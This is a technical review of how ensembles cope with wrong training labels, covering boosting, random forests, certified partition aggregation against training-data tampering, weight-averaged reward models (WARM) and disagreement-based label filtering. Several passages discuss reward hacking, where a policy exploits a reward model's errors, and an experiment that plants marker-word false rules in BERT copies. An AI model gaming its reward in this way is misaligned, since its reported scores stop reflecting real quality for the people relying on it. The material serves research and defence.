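Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong and that the first member happens to learn the true rule exactly.

1. Judged by the given labels, this member misclassifies the mislabelled examples and no others, so its weighted error is 0.2.
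2. AdaBoost multiplies the weights of the misclassified examples by (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4. Their total weight goes from 0.2 to 0.8, the same as that of the correctly labelled examples.
3. The second member trains on data in which half of the weight is on wrong labels. The true rule now has a weighted error of 50%, no better than guessing, so the second member has to learn something else.

Dietterich tested boosted trees on a medical dataset with 2,800 training examples, 560 of them mislabelled. The mislabelled examples' share of the total weight quickly rose to one half and stayed there, and many of the later trees were close to random guessing. Boosting produces very diverse members, but under label noise much of that diversity comes from fitting wrong labels.

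Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2008, in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, that AdaBoost shares this problem with a large family of boosting algorithms, those that add up members to minimise a convex loss (a loss whose slope never flattens as a prediction becomes more wrong). For any nonzero rate of random label noise, they constructed a dataset that these algorithms learn perfectly without the noise, but with it they do no better than chance.

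The construction needs only four examples, all truly positive, and two members whose scores the algorithm adds up with weights. The first member gives all four examples a positive score, so it classifies everything correctly on its own, but its score is large on one example and tiny on the other three. Some copies of the high-scoring example have the wrong label. A large weight on the first member would make the predictions for those copies strongly contradict their labels, which would make the convex loss very high. The weight therefore stays moderate, and the other three examples have total scores close to zero. The algorithm can then reduce its loss by adding the second member, which raises the score of one of the three a lot and lowers the scores of the other two a little. Those two end up with negative totals, so half of the examples are misclassified.

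The proof shows that such datasets exist, so it doesn't imply that boosting will fail on every noisy dataset. It also depends on members that cannot separate the examples by themselves, whereas a deep decision tree could easily separate them.

### Confining a wrong label to a small neighbourhood

Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* that a classifier can fit every wrong label and still do well if each one affects only a very small region around it. They call such a classifier "spiked-smooth". They disagree with both the usual view of boosting and the idea that an ensemble must avoid fitting wrong labels.

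A random forest shows how this is possible. About 63% of its trees train on any given mislabelled example, by the same arithmetic as for nearest neighbours, so the forest reproduces the wrong label at that point. At a nearby point, the result depends on how each tree divides up the space. One tree may put the mislabelled example in a thin vertical strip and another in a thin horizontal one, because they split on different features. If only 60% of the trees trained on the example extend its label to some nearby point, the wrong class gets about 0.63 × 0.6 = 38% of the votes there and loses. Bagged nearest neighbours don't vary in this way, because every member that contains the closest example copies its label.

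Wyner and colleagues tested this on 400 points spread over a square. Every point should have had the same class, but 80 were labelled with the wrong one. All three classifiers fitted the training labels perfectly. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier assigned 79% of the square to the correct class, AdaBoost with deep trees 87%, and a random forest 94%. In 20 dimensions, with 5,000 points and 20% wrong labels, the forest misclassified one of 10,000 new points and AdaBoost misclassified eight.

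These tests strongly favour smoothing, because a classifier that always predicted the common class would have been perfect. Wyner and colleagues therefore added a real pattern, a circle inside the square, and gave 10% of the points the wrong label. The lowest possible error, measured against labels with the same noise, was 10%. The forest and AdaBoost both reached about 13%, a pruned tree 18% and a one-nearest-neighbour classifier 20%.

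On real data the differences were smaller. Flipping 100 training labels in a dataset of spoken vowels raised the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier from 10.5% to 12.6%, of AdaBoost from 9.0% to 10.2%, and of the forest from 9.4% to 10.0%. Flipping 5% of the labels in five other datasets raised error by an average of 1.8 percentage points for nearest neighbours, 0.6 for AdaBoost and 0.5 for the forest.

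Their explanation for AdaBoost is that a long run behaves like an ensemble of shorter runs. When they divided 1,000 rounds of boosting into ten blocks of 100, each block fitted the training labels perfectly by itself, but the blocks made errors in different places. In another simulation, the errors of such blocks had an average correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.81 for groups of random forest trees and 0.92 for groups of bagged trees. They conclude that boosting should use deep trees and many rounds, and that stopping early is a mistake.

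This is hard to reconcile with Breiman's results. Both studies flipped 5% of the labels on the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset. AdaBoost's error rose by 0.2 percentage points for Wyner and colleagues and by roughly 1.4 for Breiman, whose AdaBoost runs usually combined only 50 trees. The number of trees may explain some of the difference. However, Wyner and colleagues added at most 5% noise to their real datasets, while boosting did worst in Dietterich's experiments at 20%. In a recent comparison, Nikolaou trained several classifiers on 4,096 simulated examples with 16 irrelevant features, where each label had a 10% to 20% chance of being wrong, depending on the example. All the classifiers fitted nearly every training label. The random forest came within 0.5 percentage points of the lowest possible error, gradient boosting (a relative of AdaBoost) within 6.4, one nearest neighbour within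 12.5 and a single deep tree within 13.1. Boosting can confine the effect of wrong labels to some extent, but forests do so more reliably.

### Networks that learn different features

Neural networks trained on the same data can also differ in the features they use. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed a theory of this in their 2020 paper *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They start from the observation that several features can each be enough to identify a class. For example, a car may be recognisable by its wheels, windows or headlights.

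In the mathematical version, each class has two such features. Most pictures of the class show both, but a small share μ show only one. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a simple convolutional network trained from random starting weights goes through the following stages.

1. Chance makes the starting weights respond slightly more strongly to one of the two features of each class, for example to wheels more than to headlights. Training amplifies that difference.
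2. Once the network can recognise wheels, it classifies most cars correctly. Those pictures then have almost no further effect on the weights, so the network never properly learns to recognise headlights.
3. The training pictures that show only headlights are still misclassified. The network fits them one at a time by memorising accidental details of each picture.
4. The network now has no training errors, but it fails on new pictures that show only the feature it missed. Its test error is about μ/2.

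A network with different starting weights may learn headlights instead. If each network learns one of the two features at random, the chance that none of ten networks learns headlights is 1 in 1,024. The ensemble learns nearly all the features, and Allen-Zhu and Li proved that its error is a tiny fraction of μ. This diversity comes from the starting weights alone, which fits the finding that training members on different resamples usually doesn't improve ensembles of deep networks.

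The theory covers ensembles in general, and its theorems assume correct labels. The memorising in stage 3 resembles what networks do with wrong labels late in training, which suggests that networks might also fit wrong labels through accidental details. But the theorems don't establish that different networks would memorise a wrong label differently, or that their errors on new pictures would cancel. The theory also predicts a gain from ensembling when every label is right, so beating a single network on noisy data is not by itself evidence that an ensemble resists label noise. Such evidence would require a larger gain with the noise than without it.

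An ensemble that collects features more completely might also learn false ones more reliably than a single network would. If annotators label every car with a roof rack as a van, for example, the roof rack predicts the label, and nothing in the theory distinguishes it from a genuine feature.

Some data come with separate sets of features, such as colour, texture and shape descriptions of the same image, which allows a more direct test of whether different features help against wrong labels. Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Multi-View Classification under Noisy Supervision via Global Anchor Consensus*, calculated an average position for each class in each feature set. They gave less weight to examples that, across the feature sets, lay far from the average of their labelled class and close to that of another, and sometimes changed their labels. On six datasets where half of the training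 labels were wrong and the errors depended on the example, the method was on average 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the best of eight alternatives. However, the method trains a single classifier on the combined features, not an ensemble, and they used the true noise rate, which is unknown in practice, to set how many labels it could change. The results are therefore evidence that different features help to detect wrong labels, but only indirect evidence that voting over them would help.

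### Disjoint data and a guarantee

Resampling limits how many members see a wrong label, but each label still reaches most of them unless the resamples are small. Partition aggregation goes further by giving each member a disjoint part of the training set. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi used this method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to guarantee predictions against deliberate tampering with the training data.

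The guarantee comes from counting how many votes flipped labels can change. The rule that assigns examples to parts must not depend on their labels, so that changing a label leaves the example in the same part. Each member's training must also be reproducible, so that a member whose data are unchanged makes the same predictions. One flipped label can then change only one member, and therefore at most one vote on any input.

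Suppose the leading class has A votes on some input and the runner-up has B. At worst, a flipped label moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. After r flips the lead is at least A − B − 2r, so the prediction cannot change as long as r is less than (A − B)/2. If 250 members give a class 160 votes and its closest rival 50, the lead is 110, so flipping any 54 labels cannot change the prediction, but flipping 55 could produce a tie.

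The same reasoning applies to errors already in the data. If at most 54 training labels are wrong, the ensemble gives this input the same class it would have given with every label correct. That class may still be wrong, since the guarantee covers only the effect of label errors. The guarantee holds for any pattern of errors, random or systematic, because the argument does not assume which labels are wrong.

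Levine and Feizi reported that the ensemble could tolerate an attacker adding or removing over 500 training images for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, while at least half of the test images remained certain to be classified correctly.

The method is much weaker on CIFAR-10 because the members need more data there. With 50 parts, each member trained on 1,000 images and was right about 56% of the time, and the ensemble was right about 70% of the time. With 250 parts, each member had only 200 images, and accuracy fell to about 35% for the members and 56% for the ensemble. The number of changes the ensemble could tolerate also fell, from nine to five. More parts give an attacker more votes to change, but weak members spread their votes over more classes, so the winning class has a smaller lead. A standard network trained on all of the data is right on more than 90% of the images.

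If an attacker can change only labels, the images remain reliable, and most of this loss of accuracy disappears. Each member can learn general visual features from all the images without their labels, and use the labels in its own part only for the final classification. With 1,000 parts of 50 labels each, the CIFAR-10 ensemble was about 89% accurate, and its predictions on at least half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand over 300 flipped training labels. On MNIST, the guarantee covered over 600 flips for at least half of the test images. The best earlier method with a comparable guarantee tolerated 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST.

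Even these figures amount to about 1% of the labels or less, while reported error rates in real datasets start at around 8%. The guarantee is therefore useful against an attacker who can change a few hundred labels, but offers little protection against ordinary annotation errors. At a noise rate of 20%, every part contains wrong labels and every member may be affected. The vote's accuracy then depends on how well each member copes with its wrong labels and how much the members' mistakes differ, as in any other ensemble.

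## The case that averaging weights keeps what separate training runs share

The argument for averaging the members' weights is that separate training runs learn the same general rule but memorise wrong labels in different ways, so the average keeps the rule and dilutes the memorised errors.

### Why averaging weights can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks trained separately from scratch usually gives a useless network. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units computes max(0, a·x) + max(0, b·x). With a = 1 and b = −1, it returns the absolute value of x. With a = −1 and b = 1 it does the same, because the two units have swapped roles. The average of the two networks has a = 0 and b = 0, and returns 0 for every input. The hidden units of a large network can be arranged in an enormous number of equivalent ways, and separate runs from scratch are unlikely to arrive at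 the same one. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that match up the hidden units of such models before averaging.

Shared pretraining usually avoids the problem. Developers pretrain a model on a large general dataset, then fine-tune copies of it on particular tasks in much shorter training runs. The copies start with the same units in the same roles. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, attribute linear mode connectivity between fine-tuned models to the large part of their training that they share.

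In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) define the property for reward models. A model made by averaging two models' weights, in any proportion, must be at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies in the same proportion. If one model is right on 76% of comparisons and the other on 75%, an equal average of their weights must be right on at least 75.5%. They note that the property fails for models trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights.

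When the members' weights are close together, averaging them gives almost the same result as averaging the members' predictions. A network's output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in its weights. The members' differences from the average weights add up to zero, so their effects on the output cancel to a first approximation. The remaining discrepancy grows roughly with the square of the distance between members.

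### How different the members should be

Averaging the weights of ensemble members helps only if the weights differ, but if they are too far apart, the averaged model is useless.

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues popularized this kind of averaging in 2022 under the name model soups. They fine-tuned one pretrained image model many times with different hyperparameters and averaged the resulting weights instead of keeping only the best model. That same year, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues developed diverse weight averaging (DiWA), which put more emphasis on the differences between runs. They attributed much of the gain to those differences, and recommended varying the hyperparameters only mildly to preserve linear mode connectivity. A later method, Model Ratatouille, adds diversity by starting the runs from copies of the model that were first trained on other tasks.

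Checkpoints (saved copies) from one training run are often not diverse enough. Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of such checkpoints for reward models and gained less than from averaging separate runs. However, Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018) found in *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* that averaging checkpoints' weights worked at least as well as averaging their predictions. The gains from averaging within a run and across runs can also add up. In *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025), models that were already averages along their own runs could still improve when merged with each other.

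*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) may provide an example of weights that are too far apart to average well. It tested whether averaging a language model's weights from before and after further training would restore abilities lost in that training. Averaging did not restore them, and the suggested reason is that the weights had moved further apart than is usual in work on merging.

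### The WARM recipe

WARM stands for weight averaged reward models. The method has three steps.

1. Start every reward model from the same pretrained language model, which has also learned to write good answers by imitating examples. Add the same final scoring layer to each.
2. Fine-tune the copies separately on the same preference comparisons.
3. Average their weights into one reward model.

The scoring layer is trained beforehand while the rest of the network stays fixed, which keeps the fine-tuned copies from drifting too far.

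Each run sees the comparisons in a different order. The runs also vary in learning rate (the size of the updates), from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and in dropout, which switches off 5% or 10% of the units at random during training. They can also start from different checkpoints of the preceding imitation stage, taken after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. Ramé and colleagues call this last technique Baklava, and warn that starting from much earlier checkpoints makes the reward models worse.

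They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, labeled the training data by choosing the better summary in each pair. The reward models were much smaller models from the same family as PaLM-L. To test the method on a new distribution, they used 92,000 pairs of summaries written by models other than those that wrote the training summaries.

With the original labels, averaging the weights of two reward models gave almost the same accuracy on this test as averaging their predictions, and both methods were more accurate than the individual models. The gains were largest for more diverse pairs, but all accuracies were between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

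### Why weight averaging might dilute memorised labels

The two methods were very similar with accurate labels, so the case for weight averaging depends on what happens when labels are wrong. Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model adapted from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023).

In this model, each input belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 and contains several separate features, all of which point to the correct class. Feature j has strength sⱼ, and a training run learns it with probability pⱼ. The trained network has two layers. The first passes on the features the run learned and blocks the others, and the second computes a weighted sum of the learned features.

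1. In a single run, feature j adds y·sⱼ to the score if the run has learned it, and nothing otherwise.
2. Averaging the predictions of many runs averages these contributions. A share pⱼ of the runs have learned the feature, so it adds pⱼ·y·sⱼ.
3. Averaging the weights averages each layer separately. The first layer now passes on a fraction pⱼ of the feature, and the second layer's weight for it is also pⱼ times its usual size. The feature therefore adds pⱼ²·y·sⱼ.

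If two features are equally strong, and 90% of runs learn one while 10% learn the other, averaging predictions gives them influences of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9:1. Averaging weights gives them 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81:1. Ramé and colleagues add that, under similar assumptions, a feature's influence in a network with L layers would be pⱼ to the power L, where pⱼ is the share of runs that learn it. With three layers the ratio would be 729:1.

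The model does not include wrong labels, so applying it to memorisation takes a further step of reasoning. Suppose ten runs train on the same mislabelled comparison. All learn the general rule, which pushes the score towards the right answer with a strength of 1. Each also memorises the wrong label through a different accidental detail of the text, which pushes the score the other way with a strength of 2. Every run then scores 1 − 2 = −1 and reproduces the wrong label, so the average of their predictions is also wrong.

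In the weight average, the rule keeps its full strength because every run learned it. Each accidental detail has a strength of only 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so all ten add up to 0.2. The score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the averaged model gives the right answer.

But if all ten runs had used the same detail to memorise the label, that detail would also keep its full strength, and the averaged model would still reproduce the wrong label. The argument therefore depends on separate runs using different details to memorise the same wrong label.

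### A quarter of the labels swapped

Ramé and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by swapping the labels of 25% of the training comparisons. They trained two reward models on this data with identical settings, then compared averaging their weights with averaging their predictions. They published the results only as curves, so the table gives the approximate range covered by all the curves, including those for the individual models.

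| Comparisons | Range of accuracy | Averaged weights against averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Training, labels swapped | 45%–49% | lower |
| Training, labels not swapped | 89.4%–90.2% | slightly lower |
| New, same distribution as the training data | 76.6%–77.8% | similar or higher |
| New, different distribution | 70.8%–71.6% | higher |

Accuracy in the first row means agreement with the swapped labels, which is the fraction memorised, so lower is better. Averaging weights reduced memorisation, as expected from the argument. On the new distribution, averaged weights were also more accurate than averaged predictions. When Ramé and colleagues repeated the comparison with other pairs of models, the accuracy gap across all four kinds of data ranged from about 6 percentage points in favour of averaged predictions to about 2 in favour of averaged weights.

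However, the effects are small. The reward models were wrong on about 23% of new comparisons from the same distribution, so one would expect them to agree with about 23% of the swapped labels even if they had memorised nothing. They actually agreed with 45% to 49%, an excess of around 25 points, and averaging two sets of weights removed at most about 4 of those points.

The improvement on new data was smaller still. There, a pair of reward models with the same settings but no swapped labels was right about 76% of the time, so swapping a quarter of the labels lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Averaging weights beat averaging predictions by less than 1 point. Averaging more models might have helped more, but Ramé and colleagues ran this test only on pairs.

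### Using the averaged reward model

When developers use a reward model to choose or train on answers, they favour the ones it scores highest, including those it overrates, so small differences in its accuracy can grow. If they push this too far, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reward hacking was more pronounced when 25% of the reward model's training labels were random noise.

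In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Ramé and colleagues did this with up to 8 summaries from one language model and up to 1,000 from another. They scored the chosen summaries with a separate, larger reward model, the control model, which was right on 80.1% of the new-distribution comparisons.

In all four settings, with and without swapped labels, averaging two sets of weights led to better summary choices than averaging two models' predictions or using either of the two best individual models. Averaging six sets of weights did better still. With a quarter of the labels swapped, the gain over the best individual model reached roughly 0.25 points of control reward when choosing from up to 8 summaries and 0.6 from up to 1,000, compared with roughly 0.14 and 0.35 with no labels swapped. The control rewards ranged from about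 3 to 7. These results suggest weight averaging helps more when the labels are noisy.

In a second test, PaLM-L, which had labelled the training data, chose between summaries. No other method's summaries beat those chosen by the average of six more than half the time. The weakest alternative won roughly 38% of the time with the original labels and 30% with the swapped ones.

Ramé and colleagues also used the reward models for reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to earn higher scores. With swapped labels, language models trained on the weight-averaged reward models again received higher control rewards than those trained on individual models or averaged predictions. The best reached about 7, compared with about 10 with the original labels and the same penalty for straying from the starting model, so most of the damage from the noise remained.

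WARM's best-known result comes from training with the original labels. A language model trained with the averaged weights of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons judged by PaLM-L. This supports weight averaging as a defence against reward hacking but is not evidence about added label noise. For reinforcement learning with swapped labels, Ramé and colleagues report only the control reward.

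### Weak points in the argument

The derivation assumes that memorisation relies on features that few runs learn. The runs in these experiments had the same pretraining, the same scoring layer and the same wrong labels, which makes them more likely to memorise in similar ways. The small reduction in memorised labels is consistent with considerable overlap in how they memorise, but doesn't prove it, because averaging may weaken the pull towards a wrong label and still leave it strong enough to decide the answer.

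Squaring the probabilities also suppresses useful features that few runs learn. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of networks that learn either the wheels or the headlights of a car, averaging predictions would give each feature half its strength, and averaging weights only a quarter. Squaring helps if the rare features are mostly harmful. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* gives an example in which two models learn entirely different features. Averaging their weights shrinks every feature by the same factor, so the accuracy is the same as with averaged predictions.

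Averaging weights keeps the features that nearly every run learns, whether or not they are valid. Ramé and colleagues give this as a limit of their method, because if every reward model favours long summaries, the average will too. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows that random label noise can itself strengthen this kind of shortcut. In single reward models trained with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped at random, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, when the labels carried no information. If noise strengthens the preference for length in every run, averaging the weights would keep that error.

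In the same experiments, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers for a small reward model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one. The 25% that Ramé and colleagues swapped is therefore severe for some reward models and moderate for others.

The comparison with averaged predictions is also limited. Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of up to ten reward models but, because of the computation required, the predictions of only two. Averaged weights did better when both methods used two models, which is a fair comparison, but comparing the averaged weights of six models with the averaged predictions of two is not. Larger prediction ensembles were possible, since *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used three reward models, and also a version that needed less computation, with one network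 and three scoring layers. It used three because Coste and colleagues had found no gain from four or five.

Other work casts doubt on the claim in *WARM* that averaging predictions fails to improve robustness to label noise. In *Reusing Embeddings* (2025), averaging the predictions of ten small reward models gave significant gains, though these were smaller when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* (2021) trained a line of weights at once and, for a restricted type of network, calculated the exact average output of all the networks on the line. With accurate labels, this averaging was no better than ordinary training, but it outperformed the other models as the share of random labels rose.

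The results are harder to interpret because PaLM-L chose the labels treated as correct, so any systematic errors it made counted as correct in both training and testing. It also judged the win-rate comparisons. The swapped labels imitate random noise, and the experiments do not show how well weight averaging works when the mistakes are PaLM-L's own.

Ramé and colleagues also ranked their reward models by accuracy on the new-distribution test and averaged the best ones. Accuracy on that test is therefore slightly inflated, and developers choosing models this way would need a separate set of reliable labels. Adding the four weakest of the ten models delayed reward hacking but did not raise the best result.

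They mention two advantages of averaging predictions. It can combine models with different architectures or pretraining, which weight averaging cannot do, and disagreement between the models can show when a score is unreliable.

### What members share and what they forget

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested more directly whether averaging weights removes what only one of the models has learned. They trained the models on different data, unlike in the WARM runs.

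In one experiment, they fine-tuned copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They also gave each copy a false rule by inserting marker words at random in part of its training data and setting the label by the markers instead of the review. One copy might learn that a certain marker means "negative", and another that the order of two markers decides the label. Many of these labels were therefore wrong, with systematic errors that differed between copies.

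Averaging six such models almost completely removed the six false rules, leaving accuracy on them near chance. The averaged model also judged ordinary reviews better than the individual models did. A single model trained on all six datasets together kept most of the rules. When two models shared one false rule and each had one of its own, their average lost the separate rules but kept the shared one with a small drop in accuracy.

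In a second experiment, Zaman and colleagues measured how much text models memorised. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, three times on news articles. Each run used 3,000 passages, 1,000 of which were the same in all three runs. Their memorisation score is 1 for the original GPT-2 and falls as a model memorises more of a text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

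| Model | Passages seen by one run | Passages seen by all runs | Perplexity on new articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.5 |
| One fine-tuned model | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.3–35.8 |
| Average of the three models' weights | 0.65–0.66 | 0.24 | 30.6 |
| One model trained on all the passages | 0.32 | 0.32 | 27.5 |

Averaging the weights removed more than half of the memorisation of passages that only one run had seen, but almost none of the memorisation of passages that all the runs had seen. With four models, the score for passages seen by one run rose to 0.76, while the score for passages seen by all the runs stayed at 0.24.

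These results support the idea that averaging weights keeps what members share, but they are a problem for the WARM explanation. When every member trains on the whole dataset, all of them see every wrong label. The GPT-2 runs memorised the common passages separately, and the average still retained them. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because memorising a passage may differ from memorising a wrong label, and the WARM runs varied in their hyperparameters. But both show little forgetting of what every member memorised, and the GPT-2 experiment shows much more forgetting when the members' data differ.

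This suggests training each member on a different part of the data before averaging the weights. Ramé and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a version that combines reward models trained on the judgements of different groups of labellers. When Zaman and colleagues divided a fixed amount of training text among more members, the averaged models forgot more of the separate passages but became worse at predicting new text.

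Averaging is also not always better than training one model on all the data. Zaman and colleagues unbalanced the training data to make one tweet classifier biased by the author's age and another biased by the author's gender. Averaging them cut a measure of age bias from 0.185 to 0.063 and of gender bias from 0.122 to 0.047, and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. One model trained on both datasets scored 0.099 for age bias and 0.033 for gender bias, and was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the averaged model. Mixing the datasets had partly balanced them, whereas the false rules in the film reviews remained just as predictive after mixing.

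Their explanation is that different models tend to store shared knowledge in the same weights and separate knowledge in different ones. They measured how much the weights that mattered for a given ability overlapped between two models, on a scale where 0 means no overlap. In two pairs of models, the overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 for the ordinary task and 0.69 and 0.68 for the false rules. The difference is in the expected direction but modest.

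### Later tests of the same idea

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They pretrained a network on photographs in 100 classes, then trained copies of it further on photographs with a small patch in one corner that indicated the class. The patch was coloured for some copies and a black-and-white pattern for others. Every copy learned to identify the class from its own type of patch with over 98.5% accuracy.

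When two copies had learned different patches, averaging their weights quickly destroyed the ability to read either patch. When both had learned the coloured patch, the ability mostly survived, dipping slightly in the model halfway between them. Accuracy on photographs without patches barely changed when the two copies had trained separately. When one copy had continued from the other, the average reached 62.7%, compared with 61.3% for the original network. Averaging discarded what only one copy had learned, even though that knowledge was perfectly reliable on the images with patches, so it also risks discarding useful features that models rarely learn.

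Horoi and colleagues studied memorisation by merging models fine-tuned on different tasks. Late in fine-tuning, each model was mostly memorising a small number of difficult examples, which often include mislabelled ones. Merging made the models forget most of these examples, but they still classified the easy ones correctly. This supports the claim that memorised examples are lost more easily than general rules, but because the models had trained on different tasks, no two had memorised the same example.

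They also found that more training could make merging worse. On eight image tasks, models trained for 2,048 steps had an average accuracy of 90.0%, compared with 88.4% after 256 steps. But with three common merging methods, the merged model was about 3 percentage points less accurate when its members had trained for longer. Simple averaging did not get worse with longer training, but it did worse overall than the other methods on their language tasks.

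Some recent results show that averaging can preserve knowledge held by only one member. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) averaged two versions of an image generator trained with different rewards, only one of which included a defence against reward hacking, and reports that the average combined their complementary strengths. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, says that merging a specialised model with the original can recover much of the original's ability while keeping the new skill. It also recommends merging runs that differ only in their random seeds to reduce overfitting.

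In the WARM derivation, a feature that only one of two averaged models has learned still keeps a quarter of its strength. That can be enough to determine the output if no other feature opposes it, but the general rule opposes a memorised wrong label.

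## The case that disagreement between models reveals wrong labels

Averaging is meant to limit the harm from wrong labels, but it leaves them in the training data. The members can instead help to find those labels, because their predictions may differ from a wrong label or they may take unusually long to fit it.

Disagreement can reveal wrong labels only if networks respond differently to right and wrong labels. Because networks usually memorise wrong labels late, the loss on a wrong label tends to stay high for longer. In *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022) found another difference by training ten networks independently on the same data and recording when each one fitted each label. The networks learned each correctly labelled example at nearly the same time, so after any given pass through the data, almost all or almost none of them predicted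 its label. They fitted the wrong labels later, and at different times from one another.

Shwartz and colleagues also proved that in linear regression, under certain assumptions, the models' predictions move apart when further training makes every model worse on new data.

### Filtering the data before training

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999), Brodley and Friedl trained classifiers with several different learning algorithms and used them to check the labels of examples they had not trained on. A classifier votes against a label when it predicts a different class. A majority filter discards an example if more than half of the classifiers vote against its label, and a consensus filter discards it only if all of them do.

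Suppose that 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that each of three classifiers votes against 20% of the right labels and 90% of the wrong ones, independently of the others.

| Filter | Right labels discarded | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 83 of 800 | 6 of 200 |
| Consensus | 6 of 800 | 54 of 200 |

Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same examples, so a consensus filter would discard more right labels than this. Brodley and Friedl found the same trade-off on five datasets prone to labelling errors. They recommend consensus filters when data are scarce and majority filters when data are plentiful. Filtering improved accuracy at noise rates of up to 30%.

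Shwartz and colleagues built a filter for deep networks, called DisagreeNet, on the difference in timing.

1. Train several networks independently on the noisy data. After every pass, record whether each network predicts the given label.
2. Score each example by the share of all these predictions that match its label.
3. Fit two overlapping distributions to the scores and treat the examples in the lower one as mislabelled.
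4. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining examples.

If three networks all learn a correct label on the second of ten passes, its score is 0.9. If one network fits a wrong label on the sixth pass, another fits it on the eighth and the third never does, the score is (5 + 3 + 0)/30, or about 0.27.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong at random, the new network reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for a network trained on only the correctly labelled examples. With 40% pair noise, the accuracies were 91.9% and 94.3%. Gains on real labelling errors were smaller. Accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.1% on Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with about 8% wrong labels, and from 69% to 70.8% on Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with about 38% wrong labels. DisagreeNet estimated the noise rate of Clothing1M at only 17%.

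The score is an average, so it does not measure disagreement directly. An example that every network fits on the sixth pass gets the same score as one that half of them fit on the second pass and half on the tenth. Extra networks mainly give a more reliable estimate of how late an example is learned. Shwartz and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when a filter flags all the wrong labels and nothing else. With 40% random noise on CIFAR-10, one network and ten networks both scored 0.95. With 10% random noise, going from one network to ten raised the score from 0.61 to 0.94, and with 10% pair noise from 0.36 to 0.81.

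### Choosing examples during training

Filtering first and training afterwards means training twice. *Co-teaching* (2018) combines the two steps by training two networks that choose examples for each other from each small batch of data.

1. Each network calculates its loss on every example, using the given labels.
2. Each picks the examples with the smallest losses, which are the most likely to have right labels.
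3. Each updates its weights using only the examples that the other one picked.

The two networks use every example at first, then gradually keep a smaller share. Exchanging the examples they pick is meant to stop mistakes from reinforcing themselves. A network that trains on a mislabeled example will have a smaller loss on it next time and be more likely to pick it again, but the other network may still have a large loss on it.

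Co-teaching depends on the networks already being fairly reliable when they start choosing training examples for each other. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) found it more stable to train each network fully with a form of dropout, then use co-teaching only for fine-tuning.

Lee and Chung (2019), in *Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus*, objected that many small-loss examples still have wrong labels when the noise rate is high. They expected the loss on a memorised label to rise easily when the weights change, because memorising does not carry over to nearby inputs. Their method trains on all the data for ten passes, then only on examples with small losses in every one of several versions of the network. The versions can be separate networks, repeated runs of one network with dropout, or one network as it stood after each of the last few passes.

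They compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using five versions in each case. The table gives final accuracy. For methods with several networks, this is the average accuracy of the individual networks, so none of the gain comes from averaging predictions.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | One network picks its own examples | Co-teaching | Consensus of five networks | Consensus of one network over five passes |
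|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 79.5% | 85.0% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 88.2% |
| 60% random | 41.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 79.6% | 80.4% |
| 20% pair noise | 79.2% | 85.0% | 85.2% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| 40% pair noise | 57.5% | 78.8% | 79.5% | 84.0% | 86.4% |

Most of the improvement comes simply from training on small-loss examples. Having a second network choose them adds at most about one percentage point. Requiring agreement adds more, but comparing a single network with recent versions of itself worked better than comparing five separate networks, and it takes far less computation. Lee and Chung gave their method the true noise rate, which developers usually have to estimate.

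*DivideMix* (2020) keeps the suspicious examples and throws away only their labels. It also trains two networks.

1. Before each pass, fit two bell curves to each network's losses on the whole training set. The probability w that an example belongs to the low-loss curve is an estimate of the chance that its label is right.
2. Use each network's estimates to divide the data for the other network.
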